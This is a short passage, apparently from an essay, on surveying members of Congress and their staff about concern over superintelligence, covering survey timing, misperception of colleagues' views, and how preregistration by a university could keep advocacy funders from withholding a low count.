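Surveys of members of Congress may also come too late to find much misperception. In a separate Saudi survey, men who often discussed women's work with friends and relatives had very small misperceptions of what others thought. Members of Congress rarely discussed superintelligence before September 2026 and have discussed it a great deal since. If a survey in 2027 finds that they judge their colleagues' views accurately, they may still have been badly wrong in 2023.

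An accurate count might also be low. Suppose advocates expect 40 of every 100 staffers to be worried and the survey finds 12. The result would discourage worried staffers who had guessed higher, and skeptics would quote it in hearings. Groups that campaign on AI catastrophe are among the most likely to pay for the survey, and they would have the most reason to withhold that result. If a university ran the survey, it could prevent this by registering the questions in advance and promising to publish the count whatever it was. Staffers would also have more reason to trust a university with their answers.
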